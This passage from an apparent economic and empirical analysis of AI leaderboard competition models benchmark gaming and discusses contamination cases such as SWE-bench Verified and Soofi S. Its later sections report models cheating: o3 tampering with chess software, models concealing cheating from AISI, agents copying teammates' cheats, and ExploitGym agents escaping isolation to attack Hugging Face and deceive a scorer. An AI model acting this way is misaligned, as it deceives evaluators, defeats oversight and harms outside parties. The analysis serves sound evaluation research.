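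The last difference is that Lazear and Rosen's contestants choose their effort only once, in advance, without knowing whom they will face. AI labs release several models a year and can look at a rival's score before deciding how much more work to do or whether to delay a launch. A lab two points behind has a strong reason to do more work before launch, while one 40 points behind may do better to save its money for the next model.

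Repetition also reduces the role of luck. In the working-paper version, Lazear and Rosen note that if luck is independent from year to year, good and bad results cancel out over a career. Only lasting luck still matters, such as a talent nobody had recognised. For a lab, an unlucky batch of votes should matter little after several releases, while an early research discovery might help for years. A single release can still matter a lot if a lab is about to raise money or sign a large customer, and then the one-shot model is a fair approximation.

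## When effort can go into the score instead of the model

In Lazear and Rosen's model, a contestant can get ahead only by producing more. An AI lab can also get ahead by working on the score. To allow for this, split each lab's score in the two-lab contest into three parts:

score = r + b + ε

Here r is real improvement, measured in points, and ε is noise, as before. Benchmark-specific effort, b, is the points gained from work that doesn't benefit users, such as drilling a model in a test's answer format. Users pay the lab V for every point of real improvement, whatever the lab's rank, and nothing for b. Real improvement costs the lab c_r·r²/2, and benchmark-specific effort costs it c_b·b²/2.

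Write ΔW for the prize gap, W₁ − W₂. If lab A wins with probability P, its expected payoff is

P·W₁ + (1 − P)·W₂ + V·r − c_r·r²/2 − c_b·b²/2

When the labs are level, one more point of either kind raises A's chance of winning by g(0), which is worth ΔW·g(0). A point of real improvement also earns V. The lab adds points of each kind until the next one costs as much as it brings in, which gives

r = (ΔW·g(0) + V) / c_r

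b = ΔW·g(0) / c_b

With the earlier figures of a $100 million prize gap and 10 points of noise, each point is worth $2.8 million through its effect on rank. If V is $2 million and both cost parameters are $0.4 million, each lab makes 12.1 points of real improvement and spends about $10 million on gaming, which adds another 7.1 points to its score.

Both scores are 7.1 points too high, so the order is the same as if nobody had gamed, and each lab still wins half the time. The $20 million the labs spend on gaming benefits no one. Both would be better off if both stopped, but neither gains by stopping alone. If B stopped while A carried on, B's chance of winning would fall to 31%, and it would lose $19 million in expected prize money to save $10 million.

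| Prize gap | Real improvement (points) | Gaming (points) | Gaming's share of effort | Each lab's spending on gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| $50 million | 8.5 | 3.5 | 29% | $2.5 million |
| $100 million | 12.1 | 7.1 | 37% | $10 million |
| $200 million | 19.1 | 14.1 | 42% | $40 million |

Gaming's share rises with the prize gap because V rewards only real improvement and matters less as the rank prize grows. With equal costs, the share approaches one half. If gaming cost half as much (c_b = 0.2), its share would be 54% at a prize gap of $100 million. A more precise leaderboard also increases gaming's share, because it raises g(0). Doubling the number of questions would raise the share from 37% to 40% if all the noise came from sampling.

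The prize for rank also more than doubles real improvement, from 5 points to 12. Whether that makes up for the gaming depends on how much of the benefit to users the lab collects. If a point is worth $2 million to users and the lab collects all of it, 5 points was already the right amount, and the extra real work is wasteful too. If a point is worth $5 million and the lab collects only $2 million, the right amount is 12.5 points. The extra improvement is then worth about $11 million per lab after costs, but gaming offsets $10 million of that.

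Gaming leaves the order unchanged only because the labs are equally good at it. Suppose gaming is easy for A (c_b = 0.2) and hard for B (c_b = 0.8). Each lab makes 10.8 points of real improvement, but A's score averages 8.7 points higher, and A wins 73% of the time.

A similar result holds for contamination. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a set of English-French language models, describes a game in an appendix in which each developer chooses how much benchmark data to put into training. A developer's payoff rises in proportion to its lead over the others' average, minus penalties for harm to the model's general ability, for contaminating at all, and for the risk of detection. Its best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so every developer makes the same choice. Either all abstain, or all contaminate up to the level where the added risk of detection outweighs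 the added gain. If they all contaminate, none of them gains a lead, but they all still incur the penalties.

### When the two kinds of work share the same engineers

The two-effort model assigns a separate cost to each kind of work, so gaming never reduces real improvement. A lab whose engineers could do either job would have to divide their time between the two.

Economists know this problem from employment. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the test does not measure. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which are measured. When the tasks compete for a worker's attention, stronger rewards for the measured ones draw attention away from the rest. This can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and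 workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

In the two-lab contest, suppose each lab's cost is $0.3 million times the square of its total effort. One unit of effort produces either one point of real improvement or two points of gaming. A unit spent on gaming is worth $5.6 million through its effect on rank. A unit spent on real improvement is worth $4.8 million, of which $2.8 million comes through rank and $2 million from users. Each lab therefore puts all its effort into gaming, although without a leaderboard it would have made 3.3 points of real improvement. If the prize gap is $60 million instead, a unit of effort is worth $3.4 million in gaming and $3.7 million in real improvement, so each lab puts all its effort into real improvement.

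Real labs are probably somewhere between these cases. Computing power and senior researchers are scarce and can go toward the model or the score, but some test preparation needs little of either. An employer who sees the harm can pay a fixed wage instead, but nobody has that power over the rewards for leaderboard rank.

### The just-overtake game

Chen and colleagues analyse a contest with any number of labs and no noise. Each lab has a model of fixed ability θ. The labs know their own and one another's abilities, but the benchmark's maker does not. Each lab chooses an amount e of benchmark-specific effort, all at the same time, and its model gets a score v(θ, e). The lab ranked j receives a reward R_j, and its payoff is

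R_j − c(e)

There is no real improvement in this game, so all effort is gaming, and the best outcome is for every lab to do none.

The results depend on four assumptions. Costs rise at least in proportion to effort. At equal effort, a more able model scores higher. Additional effort raises the score less and less, until the score reaches a ceiling. The extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises. Chen and her co-authors checked these assumptions on Qwen2.5, a family of open models, using size as a stand-in for ability. They trained each size on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The 3-billion-parameter model needed more extra training to match the 7-billion one at 88% accuracy than at 86%, which is consistent with the fourth assumption.

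The central quantity is the "just-overtake" effort, the least effort a lab needs to pass the model ranked directly above its own when no other lab makes any effort. It can be tiny; on WinoGrande, for example, the fitted curves imply that 18 training steps of eight examples each would be enough for one Qwen model to overtake another.

Chen and colleagues first prove that in any equilibrium where no lab randomises, no weaker model scores above a stronger one. If a weaker model did, and the higher place was worth the effort to its lab, that place would be worth at least as much to the stronger lab, which could reach the same score with no more additional effort than the weaker lab spends to stay there. The stronger lab would then want to overtake, so the starting point was not an equilibrium.

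They then show that nobody games in such an equilibrium. The lab in last place gains nothing from effort that doesn't lift it a place, so it makes none. The lab above it has a better model and stays ahead without effort, so it makes none either, and the same reasoning carries on up to first place. (Ties are assumed to go to the stronger model.) For this outcome to be stable, no lab may find it worthwhile to pass the model above:

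c(just-overtake effort of the lab ranked j) ≥ R_(j−1) − R_j, for every place j from second down

If overtaking costs less than the prize gap at even one place, the game has no equilibrium in definite choices.

In a simple example, lab A's model scores 90 and lab B's scores 88 when neither spends anything to raise its score. Each extra point costs $1 million, and first place is worth $10 million more than second. B therefore spends just over $2 million to pass A. A retakes the lead for a few hundred thousand dollars, B responds, and the scores climb. Once A has spent $8 million to reach 98, B would have to spend more than $10 million in total to win, so it does better to spend nothing. A can then cut its own spending to zero and still lead 90 to 88, which makes it worthwhile for B to spend just over $2 million again.

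The labs could still settle into randomising, which the theorem does not cover. In this example, the stable way to randomise is for each lab to make no effort a fifth of the time and otherwise aim for a score between 90 and 98, with every value equally likely. B then comes first 48% of the time even though its model is worse, and the two labs together spend an average of $8 million competing for a $10 million difference. The proof that the order is correct is therefore reassuring only when no lab has a reason to game the benchmark.

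In an introductory remark, Chen and colleagues blame the arms race on rewards that are too flat. Their theorem implies the opposite, because large gaps between prizes make overtaking worthwhile, and their later discussion of reward schemes is consistent with the theorem. Suppose that passing the next model always costs $3 million under the three earlier ways of dividing $100 million. If the winner takes all, the gap between first and second place exceeds that cost, so the condition fails. If the top five share equally, it fails between fifth and sixth place for the same reason. Under the smooth decline, each step is worth only $1.8 million, so no lab games the benchmark.

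The effort needed to overtake a rival matters as much as the prize gap. Less effort is needed when models have similar scores, as they do on old benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered, such as MMLU, and on new ones so hard that every model does badly.

### Why noise changes the answer

With the same prize gap, both labs game by a steady 7.1 points in the two-effort model, while the just-overtake game has either no gaming or no stable outcome. Most of the difference comes from noise. Without it, the Lazear and Rosen model has no stable effort levels either. In the example with A and B, extra effort is worth nothing until a lab is about to overtake, when a tiny increase is worth $10 million. With noise, the same increase would only slightly improve the lab's odds of overtaking.

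Raman and colleagues prove the link between precision and instability for two labs with a constant cost per point. Suppose each point costs 1% of the prize, and that near a tie a one-point lead raises the chance of winning by more than one percentage point. If the labs are level, both gain by adding effort. If one is behind, its best choice is either to overtake or to drop to zero effort. But if it drops to zero, the other lab's best lead is small enough that the first lab would gain by overtaking it by the same margin. So for any pair of definite choices, at least one lab has a reason to change.

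Chen and colleagues write that readers can take their scores as expected scores under noise. This interpretation works if rewards follow the order of the expected scores. But customers and journalists see the actual scores, and on Arena the margins of error are larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models. The two-effort model, in which labs reach a stable outcome where they all game the benchmark, is probably closer to the truth there. The just-overtake game fits better where noise is small compared with what a lab can gain by preparing its model, as on a fixed test with thousands of questions.

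### How many tasks a lab must train on

Both models treat the benchmark as a single score that a lab can raise with some effort. Most benchmarks combine many tasks, and the method of combining them affects how much a lab must do to reach first place. Gordienko and colleagues treat such a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Training a model on a task's test data is like bribing a voter to rank that model first. They ask how many voters a lab must bribe to win.

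They worked this out for each of 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and each of 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The table gives the number of tasks for the median model.

| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks won against each rival | 29 | 12 |
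| Average win rate against the other models | 44.5 | 22 |

The simple average, the most common rule, is among the easiest to game because one large gain can offset many small deficits. A model that trails the leader by an average of 5 points across 57 subjects is 285 points behind in total. If training on a subject raises the model's score there from 60% to 100%, training on eight subjects is enough to take the lead. Under the average win rate, a gain counts only to the extent that it moves the model past rivals on that subject, so the lab has to pass rivals in most subjects.

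These medians include weak models that nobody expects to win. Under the simple average, three of the 22 models on MMLU could rank first by training on five subjects or fewer, including the existing leader, which needed none. Under the average win rate, only the existing leader could rank first within that limit.

Gordienko and her co-authors also prove that finding the set of tasks that requires the least effort is NP-hard when models are ranked by average win rate, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. That difficulty gives a leaderboard very little protection, since ordinary software found the exact answer for both of these benchmarks.

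A lab would probably need to game more tasks than the table gives, because the analysis assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score there and does no harm elsewhere, and that rivals don't respond. In the two-effort model, a rule that requires broader manipulation corresponds to a higher c_b. If c_b rose in proportion to the number of MMLU subjects, from 16 to 44.5, gaming would fall from 7.1 points to 2.5 with a $100 million prize gap. A drawback of the average win rate is that a model's score depends on which other models are on the list.

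### Weaker contestants and cheap effort

In a third model, the weakest contestants distort their effort most. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) studies contests in which each contestant knows their own ability but only the general spread of their rivals' abilities. Contestants divide their effort between creative work, which is more productive for abler contestants, and mechanistic work, such as trying out many settings, which is equally productive for everyone. The organiser wants creative work but sees only a noisy measure of overall performance. Contestants benefit from good performance even without a prize. *Performance Manipulation* lists the race between developers of language models as one example.

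The paper defines manipulation as a response to the contest in which someone does more mechanistic work, but no more creative work, than they would without it. People of low ability respond this way because mechanistic work is the easiest way for them to raise their score. More able people do more creative work because of the contest, and often more mechanistic work too.

Qiu and her co-authors also find that steeper prizes reduce the range of people who manipulate. This only seems to contradict the two-effort model, because they count people as manipulators only if they do mechanistic work and no creative work. Steeper prizes push everyone to aim higher, and mechanistic work has diminishing returns, so more people add creative work and no longer count as manipulators, even though they don't cut back on mechanistic work. The two labs in the first table never manipulate in this sense, because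 their real improvement grows with the prize gap, but their gaming also grows, from nothing to 14 points. An organiser who wants less gaming in total should not expect steeper prizes to help.

If mechanistic work becomes productive enough, everybody drops creative work and the ranking no longer reflects ability. In a leaderboard contest, the counterpart would be test preparation so easy and effective that no lab did research to raise its score, and the order would depend only on luck.

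To test the model, Qiu and colleagues used 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. A language model counted the creative and mechanistic techniques in about 1,500 of the contestants' public programs. Expert coders used about 50% more creative techniques than others, with no clear difference in mechanistic ones. This supports the assumption that more able people do more creative work. The evidence on manipulation is weaker, because all the data come from contests and cannot show what the same people would have done without one. Only about 3% of entries had public code, and contestants who share their code may not be typical.

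### One ability, known rivals, one round

Chen and colleagues' claim about the correct order assumes that models differ in one underlying ability. They allow for several skills, but only by adding them up with the benchmark's own weights. The Arena ratings that Raman and colleagues analysed suggest that labs have lasting specialities. After adjusting for each lab's overall strength and each category's difficulty, they found that 29 of 104 combinations of lab and category were either above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, did better than expected in creative writing. These specialities have become less pronounced recently. Where labs have different strengths, the correct order depends on what a user needs, so even a leaderboard that nobody games can be right only for some users.

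Describing each model by a single ability also makes it easy to assume that stronger models gain at least as much from preparation as weaker ones. The evidence for this comes from one family of models with similar training. A lab with a weaker model may have better data for a particular test, or more staff who know how to prepare for it. If so, the game could settle with the weaker model ranked first, as in the example where A wins 73% of the time.

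Labs also know less about their rivals than the just-overtake game assumes. A lab finishing a model can look up the current leader's score but not the score of a model that a competitor will release next week. This uncertainty has much the same effect as noise. If B knows only that A will score somewhere between 80 and 100, with every value equally likely, each extra point in that range raises B's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. That chance never jumps at a particular score, so B has less reason to keep making tiny adjustments. In Qiu and colleagues' contest, which has both noise and hidden rivals, an equilibrium in definite choices does exist. Chen and colleagues suggest adding noisy tests and uncertainty about competitors to their own game.

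Finally, real labs compete repeatedly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) criticises benchmark designers for treating a benchmark as a one-off measurement when its results change what labs do next. In a simulation with six types of actor, benchmarks with hidden questions did not always narrow the gap between scores and users' satisfaction.

Labs seem to react to the standings. Raman and colleagues studied 106 occasions on which one of 12 labs replaced its best model, and found that labs improve most where they lag. For every 10 points by which a lab trailed its best rival in a category, its next model gained an extra 4.8 points there. The estimate hardly changed when they corrected for the chance that an unlucky rating had bounced back. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. Both real improvement and gaming raise ratings,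 so these figures don't show which closed the gaps. Either way, overtaking takes less effort when gaps are smaller, and in the just-overtake game that makes a stable outcome without gaming less likely.

Competing repeatedly could also help labs refrain from gaming. In the two-effort example, each lab saves about $10 million a round if neither games. A lab that games first gains about $9 million once, then loses $10 million in every later round if its rival responds by gaming permanently. Refraining is therefore worthwhile for any lab that values a dollar in the next round at more than about 48 cents today. But the rival has to notice the gaming, and with 10 points of noise in each score, an extra 7 points is hard to distinguish from luck.

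## Training toward the test: contamination, test-like data and models that satisfy the grader

Training can inflate a score in three main ways. Test questions can end up in the training data, a lab can train on material that resembles the test, or a model trained by trial and error can learn to satisfy an automatic grader without doing the task. Outsiders learn about gaming in training mostly from evidence other than the scores, such as published training data, test answers that models can recite, and records of what a model did while working on a task.

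### How researchers detect contamination

The most direct way to detect contamination is an overlap search, in which a lab splits each test question into runs of, say, ten consecutive words and looks for the same runs in its training data. Outsiders usually can't do this, because most labs keep their data secret. Some benchmark makers put a unique string of characters, known as a canary string, in their files so that labs can find copies and delete them. That works only if people who copy the questions also copy the string.

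Researchers without access to the training data can test whether a model recites a benchmark by giving it part of a question and asking for the rest, or for the official answer. An exact match on details that nobody could guess, such as the wording of a comment in computer code, is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. Failure to recite proves little, because training on a question can help a model answer it even if the model can't repeat it.

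Researchers can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. The drop may mean that the model had memorised the old questions, or just that the new ones are harder. A control model from before the benchmark's publication helps to separate the two. If S is the suspect model's score and K is the control's, then

effect of memorisation ≈ (S_old − S_new) − (K_old − K_new)

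where "old" and "new" refer to the questions. Suppose the suspect model falls from 80% to 68% and the control from 50% to 45%. Then 5 points of the suspect's 12-point drop come from harder questions and 7 from memorisation. The calculation assumes that harder questions cost both models the same number of points, which is doubtful if one model is much stronger.

A drop in score is hard to interpret without a control. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical software flaws. Information about the old flaws may have appeared in the model's training data, or the replacements may be harder to exploit.

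*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Within each benchmark, models did much better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that may be ordinary familiarity, since common types of problem are more likely to have similar examples in the training data.

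### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

From August 2024 to February 2026, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report or change request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix. It passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. To produce the set of tasks, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, then dropped the faulty ones.

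On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other labs to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination.

The audit of the tests covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so correct fixes failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

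Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the record already stood at 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The record had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months.

In one of these cases, the tests required a parameter that the description left out. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. Knowing a program's history is useful to a programmer, but it doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

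To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. Other models judged whether the answers contained task-specific details and, in the strongest cases, whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

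OpenAI gives no count of such tasks for any of the models and no scores with those tasks removed. It also doesn't suggest that any lab deliberately trained on them. The projects are public and many labs train on public code, so accident could explain the contamination, but the labs' intent is unknown. The effect on rank is also unknown. If the three models had seen similar numbers of tasks, contamination would have raised all their scores and left the order about the same.

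OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases. According to Ganhotra, scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it, when it found that about 30% of those tasks were broken. If 30% are broken, a model that solves every sound task but fails the broken ones scores 70%, so a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Either some of the tests were too lenient, or the model used information that the tasks did not state.

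Labs had also seen signs of memorisation. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 both mention it in notes to their SWE-bench scores. Labs that disclose this are not cheating, but they sometimes publish scores they know may be too high, and they can benefit from contamination they never intended.

### Reworded test questions in Soofi S

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, a language model for German and English. The consortium reported that Soofi S had the highest scores in both languages among fully open models, whose developers publish their training data as well as the model. Within two weeks the consortium had to admit that the training data for Soofi S contained reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Some of them came from the widely used GPQA Diamond subset.

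The questions were in a dataset called QA-base, which the team had meant to hold rewordings of practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. Many benchmarks come with a set of practice questions, called a training split. GPQA has only a test, but the website that hosts it labels its single file "train" by default. The team's software chose files by label, so it included the test. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) give this account in a revised version of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. They offer it "as an explanation of the failure mode, not as an excuse", and accept that checking the label was their job.

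The developers deny that the contamination was deliberate, and two details support them. The same fault added questions from three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, but the team reported no scores on these, so the questions could not have inflated its results. A team trying to cheat would also have been foolish to publish the dataset, which is how members of the public found the questions.

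The team had seen nothing unusual in its monitoring. During the later part of training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Over the same period, its scores rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase. Droste and colleagues conclude that reworded questions in such small amounts produce a slow rise that looks like real progress. A lab can evidently contaminate its training data without noticing, even if it tracks its scores throughout training.

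Soofi S did gain places on GPQA itself. In first-version figures reproduced by gmagazine, it scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 33.3% for the next fully open model listed. At launch it also led a group of larger models on the German version, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). Nobody has published a clean GPQA score for the model, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

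The consortium's main claim still holds in the revised report, which leaves GPQA out for every model and withdraws a group of held-out tests that had included it. Soofi S still ranks first among fully open models, averaging 77.3% in English against 75.8% for the runner-up, and 85.3% in German against 79.4%. Its English lead over Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture, shrank from 1.8 points to 0.6, although the withdrawn tests may account for part of the drop.

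To prevent a repeat, the team now checks every file against a list of approved practice sets and runs an overlap search before training. The list is probably more useful, because a search for shared word sequences could easily have missed reworded or translated questions.

A member of the project told The Decoder that the episode shows the value of openness, because outsiders could find the problem only in published data. If a closed lab made the same mistake, outsiders would have little chance of finding it and the lab might never know. Open developers are therefore likely to be over-represented among known cases. The consortium also points to good results on secret test questions, but one of its partner companies ran that evaluation.

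### Practice on tasks like the test

Even without the GPQA questions, QA-base was an example of training on the test task. Droste and colleagues describe its purpose openly and compare it with data used for two other open models, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. Olmo 3's training included reworded practice questions from benchmarks, and Nemotron 3's included artificial questions that its developers generated from benchmark material. Training on the test task is thus an ordinary, documented practice among developers.

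The clearest measurement of the effect of training on test-like data is still the 2024 experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, in which older models caught up with newer ones once all had received the same extra training. They also studied emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. These abilities appeared less suddenly the more the models were trained for the test. Some of the apparent jumps therefore reflected whether a model could handle the test at all, rather than a sudden change in its knowledge.

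The experiment shows that the newer models' lead came from preparation and that the older models could catch up with little extra practice. But that practice may have taught them real mathematics, in which case the newer models' lead was also real. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of pure test technique, because there the newer models' lead depended on the format of the questions.

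No published study seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026. The Soofi S results allow a rougher comparison between two old coding benchmarks and LBPP, a newer one whose makers took precautions against contamination.

| Benchmark | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8% | 72.2% | 67.1% | 63.0% |
| MBPP | 70.2% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 62.8% |
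| LBPP | 31.0% | 38.1% | 32.4% | 32.1% |

Soofi S ranks first on both old benchmarks and last of these four on LBPP. The comparison with Nemotron is the most informative because the two models share an architecture, so their scores should differ mainly because of their data. Soofi S leads by 1.6 and 2.7 points on the old tests and trails by 7.1 on LBPP, as one would expect if it had been trained on more data resembling the old tests.

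Other explanations are possible. LBPP is much harder, and Nemotron's data may be better preparation for hard problems. The gaps between Soofi S, Olmo and Qwen on LBPP are also small enough to be noise. Nobody has trained a version of Soofi S without QA-base, which would be the direct way to test QA-base's effect.

There is a good case that much of this practice is harmless or even useful, because users ask for help with the same kinds of task. Practice with a test's format can also make a score more accurate. When the Soofi S team first ran a set of competition mathematics problems, its model scored 9.8% and Nemotron scored 5.6%, because the test software was cutting off long answers before they reached a result. With that corrected, the scores were 79.4% and 64.0%. The testers were at fault here, but a model can fail for equally trivial reasons if it presents its answer in the wrong format,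 and a little practice removes that error.

Evaluators can distinguish real improvement from test technique by checking whether the gain carries over to users' own requests and to other tests of the same skill in different formats. In the two-effort model, practice that carries over counts as real improvement and the rest as gaming, though most practice probably produces some of each.

Developers choose this data deliberately, and some say so. It is much less clear whether any particular lab has ranked higher because of it. Labs that keep their data secret don't publish what they would have scored without it. For Soofi S, the first places on HumanEval and MBPP look the most doubtful, but the evidence is too weak to say that training on such data produced them.

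### How a model learns to satisfy the grader

Labs also train models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. The method suits programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. These training tasks often have the same form as benchmark tasks. In programming, for example, both may consist of a problem and a set of tests the solution has to pass.

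Reward hacking occurs when a model satisfies the grader without doing the task as intended. If a shortcut passes, reinforcement learning makes the shortcut more common, just as it would a good solution.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model tries to solve tasks honestly in 95% of attempts and succeeds in 20% of those. In the other 5% it takes a shortcut that passes 90% of the time. Shortcuts then make up 19% of all passing attempts. If each round of training makes the model copy the mix of its own passing attempts, the odds of a shortcut are multiplied each round by

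0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 1 | 19% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 52% | 56% | 10% |
| 3 | 83% | 78% | 3% |

The pass rate more than triples while honest solutions almost disappear. In real training, models also get better at solving tasks honestly, and labs look for shortcuts and repair their graders. But the example shows why hard tasks are the most dangerous. If honest attempts succeeded 60% of the time, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.5 per round.

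This result can occur without anyone at the lab wanting it. Competition for rank can contribute, because a lab that wants higher benchmark scores has a reason to train on more tasks of that kind and to spend less time checking each grader. But a lab without rivals would still use automatic graders, since they are much cheaper than human ones.

### How often models cheat

The measured rates vary widely because researchers use different tasks and count different things. In 2025, the research group Palisade told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. According to the final figures in Ward (2026), *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won by ordinary play, while the earlier o1-preview attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs. These figures are a poor guide to everyday work because the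 models had no honest way to win.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its own cybersecurity tests. CyberScoop reports that all five models tested tried to cheat: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%.

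This kind of cheating does not necessarily inflate published scores. AISI staff read the records of each capability test by hand to look for it, and to the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected the results they report.

Cheating can inflate scores substantially where nobody checks for it. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records. Kouremetis reports that under the standard instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The other 15.4 points, or 37.1% of all passes, involved cheating. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their honest rates. Because the inflation varies so much between models, it can easily change their ranking. A model that passes 50% of tasks but solves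 only 10% honestly would rank above one that passes 40%, all honestly.

Earlier audits of Cybench, a well-known set of cybersecurity tasks, had found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of records, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The difference may come from newer models, from what the models had access to, or from how closely the auditors looked. Kouremetis also notes that Anthropic reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 without an audit for cheating, so readers can't tell whether cheating contributed to those rates, or by how much.

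Asking models not to cheat helps only partly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four cases a stricter instruction increased cheating.

Seeing other models cheat can also make a model more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents with that experience cheated, compared with 32% of agents without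 it. A benchmark that lets teams of agents share their work could therefore produce far more cheating than tests of single agents would suggest.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents cheating on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI confirmed its involvement. There is no sign that it wanted its agents to raise their scores this way, or that the episode improved its ranking.

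These tests show that cheating can raise a model's pass rate far above its honest rate, and that a lab which publishes a pass rate without reading the records benefits from any cheating, whether or not it intended to. None of them shows that a lab encouraged its models to cheat, or that cheating earned any lab a particular place on a public leaderboard.

### The low rates of December 2026

The newest models from two labs cheat much less. The AI security company Gray Swan opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests, to the public on December 1, 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant.

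| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. Their order is uncertain, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between these seven and the worst models is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers.

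This is compatible with the tournament models, even though one might expect OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models to cheat the most because those labs are among the ones with the most to gain from first place. The tournament models predict how labs will act when an action raises their rank, and cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios raised no lab's rank. The company keeps its test items private, and it launched the tracker after these AI models had come out.

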